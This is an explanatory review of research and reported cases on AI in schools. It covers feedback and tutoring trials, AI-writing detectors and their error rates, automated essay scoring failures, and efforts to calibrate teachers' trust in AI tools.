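Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested the tool FeedbackWriter in an economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each rubric item, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences in a student's essay, judged whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. The teaching assistant could adopt, edit or dismiss the comment, and students saw only what the teaching assistant chose to insert.

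Lu and colleagues randomly chose which assistants would see AI suggestions on the first assignment, then swapped the groups for the second. The study covered 1,366 drafts, 703 of them with AI suggestions. Students who received AI-assisted feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on their revised essays, after adjustment for the quality of their first drafts and other differences. The researchers report this as 0.50 standard deviations, but the final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, which would make the effect about 0.3. They probably divided by the smaller variation that remained after their adjustments.

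GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. If it interpreted a rubric item incorrectly, its comments could have led students to follow the same interpretation, which would then have raised their scores. Its judgments matched a human expert's in 84.6% of cases in a sample of 60 essays, so such errors could account for some of the gain. The researchers did not use the assistants' own marks because these varied too much from one assistant to another. Marks from people who did not know which feedback each student had received would have been more convincing.

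People marked the optional quiz after the revision without knowing which students had received AI-assisted feedback, and the results showed no detectable difference in learning. The analysis compared students with equally good final drafts, which could hide any learning that came from revising better, but the paper's estimates imply that including that learning would add less than half a percentage point. Lu and colleagues suggest that a single revision gave students too little practice with each idea. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* nevertheless presents the study as evidence that AI can improve learning outcomes.

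Students' revisions also improved more when assistants adopted more of the AI's constructive comments, by about half a percentage point per comment. This is only a correlation, because researchers randomly chose which assistants saw suggestions but not how many each assistant adopted. Assistants may have adopted more for essays with gaps that were easy to fix, and those essays might have improved more anyway. Researchers would have to vary the number of comments at random to find out whether extra ones help. Until then, the result is not a reason for teachers to accept more suggestions.

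The trial also doesn't show whether the assistants accepted the right suggestions. They kept 88.7% of the AI's judgments about rubric items, which is close to the rate at which the AI agreed with the expert. As Teacher D in the example of the 100 scripts shows, someone can accept suggestions at a rate near the tool's accuracy and still make many wrong decisions. With the tool, the assistants gave an average of 286 words of feedback instead of 157, in about the same time per essay. Students may therefore have benefited from getting more feedback, whether or not each comment was better.

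### Lesson materials written with AI

In a trial in Turkey, students became less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, randomly assigned teachers in a chain of middle and high schools to receive the assistant or teach as usual. The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students for ten weeks in spring 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). The assistant was based on ChatGPT and adapted to the national curriculum. Teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

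Students' intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in a subject for its own sake, fell by 0.11 standard deviations. They rated their classes as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Motivation fell more where teachers had already been using AI heavily. Average academic performance did not change, but students of lower-performing teachers did worse and lost confidence.

The trial identified lower-performing teachers by their students' earlier marks, so some of them may have been good teachers with weaker students, in which case the harm might depend more on the students than on the teacher. Sungu told Barshay that stronger teachers may revise AI drafts while weaker ones use them as they are. This is plausible, but the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, which could have contained mistakes or been correct but dull. Teachers in the comparison group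 were also free to use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of providing this assistant rather than the effect of using any AI.

The teachers' average view of whether AI helps students learn did not change, but those who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic. The heavier users' pessimism at least fits the larger fall in their students' motivation. The lighter users' optimism is harder to justify, because the trial found no average gain in performance.

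### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials reported in 2026 tested tutors that students talk to directly, and their results differ widely. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone by Google and the organisation Fab AI. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice site, in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied a tutor at a large US public university. (A different Liu led the Washington classroom study.)

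| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 48 maths classes, grades 7 and 8 | Pupils needing extra maths help in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| How they used the tutor | In lessons that teachers planned and led | During set practice time, when they chose to ask | Through access built into their courses |
| Comparison group | Usual lessons without Gemini | Usual extra help, often with other software | Classes without the tutor |
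| Outcome | Maths test from an outside organisation | National maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 after eight weeks of lessons | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | −0.37 among sections of the same course |

Teachers in Sierra Leone introduced each lesson's aims, wrote prompts to start the conversation, and had pupils work with Gemini in pairs. Afterwards, they led a class discussion and summed up the main points. Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, a quarter more than Google had asked for. A monitor at each school charged the devices and dealt with technical problems. The comparison classes had neither the devices nor these lessons, so the 0.26 is the effect of the whole arrangement, and Gemini's own contribution could be much smaller.

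In Tennessee, the daily sessions gave pupils time to practise, but pupils decided whether to ask Khanmigo for help. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils' use of it did not detectably change.

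The gains in Tennessee were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the extra practice may explain all of them. Pupils used Khanmigo so little that the trial provides little evidence of how well it teaches those who engage with it. In *StudentBench* (2026), students worked through set tutoring sessions, and AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, a US test for entry to graduate school. Oreopoulos told the news site Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way.

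At the US university, the tutor may have replaced more useful work. Students with access to it participated much less on their courses' websites, by 0.90 standard deviations, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the tutor may reduce engagement with existing learning activities. Estimated academic losses were greater among students who were the first in their families to attend university. The evidence of lower grades was weaker across all courses, where the estimated loss of 0.29 standard deviations was not significant at the 5% level.

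Final grades also measure learning less directly than a separate test would, because they often include homework and participation. If they did in these courses, students who neglected the course site could have lost marks without knowing less at the end. Time on the site is an imperfect measure of effort too, since students might have asked the tutor for explanations they would otherwise have looked up there.

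The two school trials also used different tests. Half the questions on the Sierra Leone test covered topics taught during the trial, while the Tennessee trial used a broad test that the district already gave. Tests that closely match recent lessons tend to show larger gains. The Sierra Leone estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee estimates, so the true effects may differ less than the headline figures do.

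In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), university instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors, coaching agents and role-play exercises. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes. Measures of engagement and satisfaction did not detectably change.

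Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with Liu and colleagues' result to the instructors' freedom to design and refine their own tools. That may be right, but the trials also differed in their subjects, outcome measures and support for instructors. Li and colleagues' instructors had volunteered, taught mainly applied science and maths courses, and received technical help. One found the AI's answers too inaccurate and had no time to improve them, so did not give the tool to students. The main analysis excluded that class, but analyses that included it gave similar results. The trial is therefore good evidence about tools that interested instructors have designed and checked, but less so about tools that a university switches on without that work.

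### Applying a trial to another classroom

A teacher can expect a result similar to a trial's only if they use the tool in a similar way, with similar pupils and in place of similar work. Suppose a teacher reads about the Sierra Leone trial and gives pupils access to Gemini for homework. The software is the same, but the pupils will choose when and how to use it, as they did with Khanmigo in Tennessee, so the teacher has little reason to expect a gain of 0.26. A teacher has better reason to expect some benefit, even with another company's tutor, if they plan lessons around the tool, have pupils work in pairs and lead the discussion afterwards.

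A trial's result depends just as much on what the tool replaces. If pupils already use good practice software, adding an AI tutor may achieve little. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in at least some comparison sessions, so the small gains there don't rule out larger gains from Khan Academy in a school with no practice software. A trial that compares a tool with ordinary lessons can't show whether it is better than a cheaper tool without AI.

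An average can also be a poor guide for a particular class. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with stronger maths gained more. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started equally far below would gain about 0.06. A teacher whose pupils are mostly behind should therefore expect much less than the average gain. The comparison with a normal year's progress doesn't transfer easily to richer countries either. Google equates the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year.

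Suppliers may emphasise the figure that suits them. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan focuses on a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The paper does report this figure, which is relevant to a teacher who can keep pupils practising all year. The estimate of 0.06 to 0.08 is more useful to a school deciding whether to adopt the programme, because it includes pupils who left the extra sessions during the year.

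A trial that finds a clear gain in learning doesn't show how often the AI tutor's explanations are right, because pupils can learn from a tutor that makes some mistakes, particularly if a teacher corrects them.

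## Tools in use whose errors reached students

Documented cases of AI tools making mistakes in ordinary schools include only the errors that someone noticed and reported. They also leave out the tools' successes, which newspapers rarely report. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often AI teaching tools fail, but they can show how a wrong output gets past the people who could have stopped it.

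### AI-writing detectors

Teachers use AI-writing detectors to look for cheating, so a wrong flag can lead to an accusation against an honest student. District Administration reported a 2024 survey in which 68% of teachers had used a detection tool, but only 28% knew how to respond if they suspected a student of misusing AI. The share of teachers who said students had got into trouble over real or alleged AI use rose from 48% to 64%.

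*As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) reported that most US states had issued guidance on AI but few had included concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reported that some universities had abandoned detectors.

The makers of Pangram and GPTZero, two leading AI detectors, claim that their tools flag less than 1% of human-written text as AI-written. Four studies from 2026 tested this claim. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* and Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues' *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used abstracts of scientific papers. *Synthetic Sources* used a mixture that included news articles and Reddit posts. Isley, Gaebler and Goel's *AI-written admissions essays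 are widespread but penalized* used essays submitted to a US master's programme before ChatGPT was available. The table lists the studies in this order.

| Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | Wrongly flagged by GPTZero | AI-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% | Not tested | Pangram: 27% to 45%, depending on the field |
| 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Pangram: 19%; GPTZero: 44% |
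| 200 texts of several kinds | 0% | 0% | None |
| Application essays from 2020–22 | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants | Unknown |

These results support the makers' claims for text that people wrote without AI. In both studies of abstracts, though, the detectors missed AI text far more often than they wrongly flagged human text. Karr and colleagues found that even when AI had written a completely new abstract for a paper from 2013–15, GPTZero missed it about 16% of the time and Pangram about 3%. *Synthetic Sources* was the only study in which the detectors caught every AI text. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a student wrote without AI.

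The application essays are the closest of these texts to schoolwork. Each applicant submitted about five, so the error rate for a single essay was lower than the rates in the table. But Isley and colleagues counted only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI written" labels. When they also counted lower-confidence labels and "mixed" (part human, part AI), the rate of wrong flags per essay rose about tenfold. A teacher who treats "mixed" as proof is therefore using a much less reliable test than the one in the table.

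Isley and colleagues also removed headers, formatting and the essay questions before running the detectors. This changed the label on 2.7% of all the essays, usually from AI to not AI. A teacher who pastes in a whole document, including the question, may see more essays wrongly flagged as AI than the researchers did.

Early detectors had a reputation for unfairness to people writing in a second language, and a 2023 paper by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, reported this problem. Isley and colleagues found that the detectors they tested were no more likely to wrongly flag international applicants, or those who had submitted English test scores, than other applicants. A teacher who avoids current detectors only because of the 2023 finding may be trusting them too little. However, applicants to a competitive master's programme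 probably write better English than most school pupils who are still learning the language, so Isley and colleagues' result may not hold for those pupils.

Detectors may also flag work that students wrote themselves and then polished with AI. Karr and colleagues had the model Gemini 3 Flash reword real abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded abstracts from 2013–15 and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. For abstracts from 2023–25, the figures were 80% and 49%. The researchers describe this kind of rewriting as honest editing that follows typical guidelines. That is debatable, because they asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which many teachers would not allow. The flags were also correct in that AI had written much of the wording. But the teacher may want to know whose ideas the text contains, which a detector can't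 show.

The same study ran AI texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors, and each detector then caught fewer than 4% of them. A student who has AI write a whole essay and then uses a humanizer is therefore less likely to get caught than one who only has AI tidy up a draft. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. They recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking students to explain their work.

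Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the essays it flags if few students cheat. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80% of these and 2% of the essays students wrote themselves. It flags 80 AI-written essays and 18 student-written ones, so about 18% of its flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the same detector flags 16 of them and about 20 of the other 980, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

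Recent tests suggest that the best detectors wrongly flag fewer than 2% of honest essays. At a rate of 0.2%, the detector would wrongly flag about two of the 980 essays, which would make up 11% of all the essays it flags. But if an honest student submits 20 essays a year and wrong flags are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is about 33% at a rate of 2% and 4% at a rate of 0.2%. In a school of 1,000 honest students, even the lower rate would wrongly flag about 39 of them at least once a year.

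Teachers who give up detectors can still suspect students of using AI, and their own guesses may be less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, about half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. About a third of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written were human according to GPTZero. The reported figures imply that the officers also suspected about a third of all the human essays. At that rate, if they judged 1,000 essays of which AI had written 20, they would wrongly suspect more than 300. They might be more cautious if AI essays were rarer, and GPTZero's labels are imperfect, but the officers' error rate is still far higher than the detectors'.

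The officers' suspicions also seem to have influenced their ratings. They gave lower ratings to essays they thought AI had written, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for a separate measure of quality. Unlike a student accused because of a detector's score, an applicant can't respond to a suspicion that nobody has stated.

In the 2024 survey, more than half of teachers said that AI had made them doubt more often whether students' work was their own. *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships* (Prothero, 2026) describes a report on how AI can fuel mistrust and how educators can repair it. According to Government Technology, the higher-education association EDUCAUSE warned in May 2026 that AI was straining trust between instructors and students. In a survey reported by Education Week (2025), half of students agreed that using AI in class made them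 feel less connected to their teachers. That question was about AI use in general, so it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from detectors.

### Scores on state tests

Massachusetts considered automated essay scoring because it could give students, parents and schools their results sooner, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). The software learns from thousands of essays that trained people have scored. In grades 3 to 8, it scores each essay first, and people check 10% of them. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

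*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not match their essays. An assistant superintendent re-marked three essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, but the third essay had received 0 out of 7 and deserved a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state put the total at about 1,400 of 750,000 essays and blamed a temporary technical problem, which it said was resolved in early August. Families usually get full reports in the autumn, so many may never have seen the wrong scores.

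The state sends schools preliminary results so that they can report mistakes, and it says it learned of the problem this way. If human scorers had checked a random 10% of all the essays, they would have seen about 140 of the faulty ones. That is fewer than one in 500 of the essays they checked, too few to have much effect on an overall agreement figure. The Lowell teacher was able to notice the problem from just a few essays by having an idea of what their scores should have been.

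The assistant superintendent suggested that checking 10% of essays might not be enough for such important results. The state still plans to combine computer and human scoring in 2027, when a shorter test will replace essays in grades 3 to 5 with questions answered in one or two paragraphs. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, the state will not release individual students' answers to these questions. Teachers in those grades will find it harder to catch errors as the Lowell teacher did, because they won't be able to compare an answer with its score.

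In Texas, the dispute is about whether the scores are wrong. The state turned to automated scoring after it added essays at every grade level. Officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Dallas asked for thousands of tests to be rescored, and about a third of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A district is most likely to challenge scores that look too low, so this doesn't mean that a third of all scores were too low. Two competent people can also give the same essay different scores.

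Some Texas district leaders challenged the computer scoring in a 2024 lawsuit and lost. The court accepted the state's expert evidence that the scoring was valid and reliable. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the system as accurate, reliable and fair. The software passes essays to human scorers when it has low confidence in its own score. It performed badly on those essays, which suggests that its confidence was a useful guide to which essays people should check.

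### A marker that accepted lists of keywords

Edgenuity, an online platform that provides lessons and marks the work, became more important when schools closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. By September 2020, more than 20,000 US schools used it, including schools in 20 of the country's 25 largest districts, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*.

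That month, Monica Chin of The Verge reported that a 12-year-old in Los Angeles got 50 out of 100 on his first history assignment less than a second after submitting it (reposted in Low, 2020, *Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade*). His mother, the history professor Dana Simmons, realised that no teacher could have read his answers so quickly. She looked at the model answers and guessed that the software was searching for keywords. From then on, her son wrote two sentences followed by a list of words that might be relevant, and got full marks on every assignment.

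Other students had found similar tricks. One pasted the question into the answer box and got full credit "pretty much every time." Edgenuity did not respond to The Verge's requests for comment, but it explained on its help pages that some answers would get 0% if they contained no keywords and 100% if they contained at least one, according to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*. The software was therefore working as designed. Its rule might have worked reasonably well for students who were trying to answer the question, but it stopped measuring knowledge once students learned how it worked. Testing the software on old answers from students who weren't exploiting the rule would not have revealed the problem.

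Teachers could read the answers and override the marks. Most of the students Chin interviewed had never seen a teacher do so, and one thought that any teachers who did read the answers didn't care. She spoke to only eight students, so this is weak evidence about teachers in general. One developer estimated that short answers made up less than 5% of the course content, so teachers may have had little reason to look closely at them.

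The boy's mother investigated because of his low mark, but nobody had a reason to complain about his later perfect marks. The flaw became public only because she chose to tell people. Imagine Learning, which now owns Edgenuity, says teachers stay in control of a newer tool that gives AI feedback on short pieces of writing. Teachers also had control of Edgenuity's marks in 2020, so having control matters less than how often they use it.

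### Credit for ideas that were missing

Students are much less likely to act on an AI's mistake if it is in their favour. Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied this in 8th-grade science classes in the midwestern United States (*Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*). Students used a simulation to design a roller coaster and wrote an essay about the physics. A program called PyrEval then checked each essay for six important ideas, such as the relationship between height and energy. Students received a chart with a green tick beside each idea the program had found and an orange question mark beside each one it had not, and then revised their essays.

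The researchers checked 360 judgments the program made in its feedback on 60 students' first drafts. Of these, 91 were wrong, or about 25%.

| The program's mistake | Cases | Student revised that idea |
|---|---|---|
| Credited an idea that was missing | 67 | 15 (22%) |
| Marked an idea as missing when it was there | 24 | 22 (92%) |

Students knew that the feedback might be wrong, and the chart showed how confident the program was in each judgment, but neither seems to have helped them much. The paper's figures imply that they revised 58 (72%) of the 81 ideas that had a question mark and really were missing. They were at least as likely to act on a wrong question mark as on a right one. Perhaps rewording an idea they already understood was easier than adding one they did not.

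Undeserved credit stays hidden because, as with marks that are too generous, nobody has a reason to complain. A student who has left out an idea may not know that it belongs in the essay, and a tick suggests that nothing more is needed. A wrong question mark at least sends the student back to the essay, where they can find the idea.

These errors can also mislead a teacher about the whole class. The program found 255 of the 360 ideas (71%), but the correct figure was 212 (59%). A teacher who used the charts to decide what to teach next would have thought the class understood more than it did.

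It isn't clear how much the undeserved credit harmed learning. Students who left more of it uncorrected did slightly worse on a later test, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 34 students had the results needed for the comparison. Dey and colleagues cite an earlier study of short answers in which leaving undeserved credit uncorrected did harm learning. The students in their own study also did other activities on the topic, which may have taught them the missing ideas.

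### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Accurate predictions can still do little to help students. In 2012, Wisconsin launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student and their school to estimate whether the student would finish high school on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction promised that early predictions could lead to "critical interventions" to keep students from dropping out. About two-thirds of schools logged on regularly, and school counsellors were the main users (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*).

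The system sorted students well. About 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk, so high-risk students were about ten times as likely not to graduate on time. Counsellors could sensibly have used the label to decide whom to talk to first, but if they had assumed that every high-risk student would not graduate on time, they would have been wrong about seven times in ten.

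Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing students whose risk scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for a higher category. These students were nearly alike except for their label, so any difference in their graduation rates would probably come from how schools responded to it. The higher label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the warnings may have helped a little or not at all.

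Trials elsewhere were also disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US Department of Education trial that began in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with an early-warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades.

Wisconsin's result may have been weak because the individual scores added little to what officials could already see. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a school, test scores and other facts about individual students were only weakly related to whether they graduated. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have directed help just as well by choosing schools and districts, without scoring individual students. They caution that this may not apply to states with very different populations.

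The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (April 2023) criticised the system for using race and income to score students. Perdomo and colleagues found that its predictions were more accurate for non-white students than for white ones. They warned that this difference could still lead schools to put white students ahead of non-white students who were equally at risk.

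Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause and said it wanted to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. The department had advised schools to consider high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department never prescribed what schools should do for them. No one systematically recorded what schools did, so the state had no good way to tell whether the help had failed or had never been given.

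## Training, work routines and rules meant to correct trust

Schools, designers and lawmakers try to correct teachers' trust in AI by training teachers, changing the order in which they work and requiring a person to review the output. Any of these can make teachers accept fewer wrong outputs just by making them accept fewer outputs overall. A remedy makes teachers better judges only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. A remedy that doesn't change this gap can still help by bringing their overall rate of acceptance closer to what the tool's reliability warrants.

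### Training teachers to trust AI more

Nazaretsky and colleagues published a training programme in 2022 with the stated aim of increasing teachers' trust in AI. They worked with school science teachers and an assessment tool called AI-Grader, using both real and synthetic data. They believed that misconceptions and fears, such as those about mass unemployment and privacy violations, made teachers reluctant to adopt AI. They therefore explained how AI makes decisions, particularly in comparison with human experts, and how it can add to teachers' strengths without replacing them. Afterwards, teachers were less concerned about AI, trusted it more and were more willing to use it in class.

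The two explanations should affect calibration differently. A teacher who compares AI-Grader's decisions with experts' can see where the tool goes wrong and which scores to check. Reassurance about jobs may be true, but it would raise trust just as much if AI-Grader marked badly.

Whether more trust helps depends on the tool. As in the example of the 100 scripts, a teacher who can't tell a tool's good scores from its bad ones gains by accepting more of them only if the tool is more accurate than the teacher. A trust questionnaire would show the same rise whether or not the tool is more accurate.

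Nazaretsky and colleagues advise future trainers to concentrate on concrete teaching tasks and on specific tools that teachers find helpful. This is also good advice for calibrating trust, since teachers learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. In the workshops described in *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces*, teachers got some evidence of the software's reliability by comparing its grading with their own, and noticed that it was sometimes too strict or differed from theirs.

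Studies of AI training seldom measure teachers' judgment. Researchers mostly evaluate the training through self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026, *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*). For example, Looi et al. (2026) set out to study how a programme in Singapore affected teachers' perceptions of AI, their plans for using it and their understanding of its ethics. Self-reports are a poor substitute for a test, because some teachers who completed both in *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2026) overestimated their knowledge and others underestimated it.

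### Teaching people when to trust AI

Haritz and colleagues argue that AI education should make people's trust match what a system can do, which will sometimes mean lowering that trust. In one of their proposed lessons, students sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a diagram and write them as a program. Students who have built a classifier themselves should understand why it makes mistakes, and so be less likely to abandon it after one error or to trust it with cases it was never built for.

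The aim seems right, but Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether such lessons improve calibration. Part of their argument also treats greater use as better calibration. They cite experiments in which Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Greater willingness improves calibration only if people had been using the algorithm too little.

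Two experiments with school students suggest that the form of the lesson matters. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief introduction. All 36 then solved eight maths puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong.

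Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop in which pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school practised evaluating and revising prompts and answers. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

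| | Accepted good suggestions | Accepted poor suggestions | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Estonia, four-minute text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
| France, two-hour workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

The suggestions were ChatGPT's answers in the Estonian study and the prompts in the French one. The Estonian text made students less trusting and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected more right answers, a statistically significant rise, and accepted fewer wrong ones, but that seven-point fall was not significant. Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains this, because aversion should also have made students accept fewer wrong answers. But students did accept fewer, and a sample of 36 is too small to rule out aversion.

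Slower decisions did not clearly help either. Students who spent longer on ChatGPT's answers rejected more of the wrong ones, but also more of the right ones.

The French results are more encouraging. Pupils who had attended the workshop were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. But the wider gap in the table could be due to chance, and the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random.

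The French and Estonian results may differ because the French pupils practised checking AI output, while the Estonian students only read about its faults. The studies also differed in the students' ages, tasks and lesson length, and neither included teachers. Puppart and Aru describe an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so short texts can work.

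General warnings to be sceptical of AI seem to do little to correct trust. The research centre TRR 318 describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. More specific warnings have worked better. In another experiment, described by Puppart and Aru, people relied less on wrong advice after reading that a model's accuracy falls on unfamiliar data.

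In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made Australian adults less willing to ask it riskier questions but had no detectable effect on their willingness to ask safer ones. AI training should aim for this kind of selective change, though the trial measured intentions rather than behaviour. A similar lesson for teachers might show that a marking tool is reliable on factual answers but handles irony poorly.

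Knowing more about AI can also bring misplaced confidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate people overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. If the same is true of teachers, an AI course could make them more confident in their ability to check AI output without improving that ability.

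### How trained educators checked their own chatbots

Xiao and colleagues studied what 87 educators in higher education did after an online course on AI's limits, writing prompts and evaluating output. The educators built 214 chatbots, of which 36 reached students or staff. The researchers compared the builders' tests of these chatbots with 902 later conversations.

The chatbots' builders had already tried 91% of the ordinary uses that the researchers later saw. Counting each form of misuse separately for each chatbot, they had tried only 6 of 23, such as demanding an answer or asking the chatbot to write an assignment. The builders had often foreseen the problem but not checked their solution. Of the failures in which a chatbot gave users the answer, 92% came from chatbots that had already been instructed not to.

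Chatbots that were tested more did not fail less often, perhaps because most tests imitated a cooperative student. The study shows that educators who have just learned to evaluate AI output may still test a tool mainly where it is likely to work. It can't show whether the course helped, because nobody measured the educators' skills beforehand.

The researchers who ran the Greek marking experiment are developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School, "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." She wants to show teachers when their own judgment is likely to fail and to build the habit of challenging AI. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the team will examine whether more targeted guidance makes people less likely to accept incorrect recommendations. They will also need to count the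 correct recommendations that teachers reject, because the Estonian text would look mildly helpful if judged only on the acceptance of incorrect ones.

### Changing how teachers work with the tool

Asking teachers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is the measure with the best evidence from people in teaching. In the Chinese experiment with trainee teachers, it helped when the AI's advice was misleading and made no clear difference when the advice was good, so the trainees became better at handling bad advice rather than just more suspicious of all advice. It is not yet known whether experienced teachers would benefit as much when marking a whole class's work.

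Most of the other proposals come from research on different kinds of decisions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists several, including a delay before the AI's recommendation appears and a display of the AI's confidence. It also reviews earlier studies and concludes that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. Of these proposals, confidence displays have had a small test on teachers. The 14 teachers in Singapore accepted far fewer marks when the marks were labelled low-confidence.

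Links to sources may work better than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. A marking tool could similarly place the relevant rubric line beside the passage it applies to. This would need separate testing, since highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect on the tutors who judged praise.

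A school could also make teachers give a reason before they accept an AI's mark. This appears to be untested on teachers, and if the AI supplies a reason, they can copy it, as the Chinese trainees who saw misleading advice before judging often did. A teacher's reason would be better evidence of checking if it had to be written before seeing the AI's.

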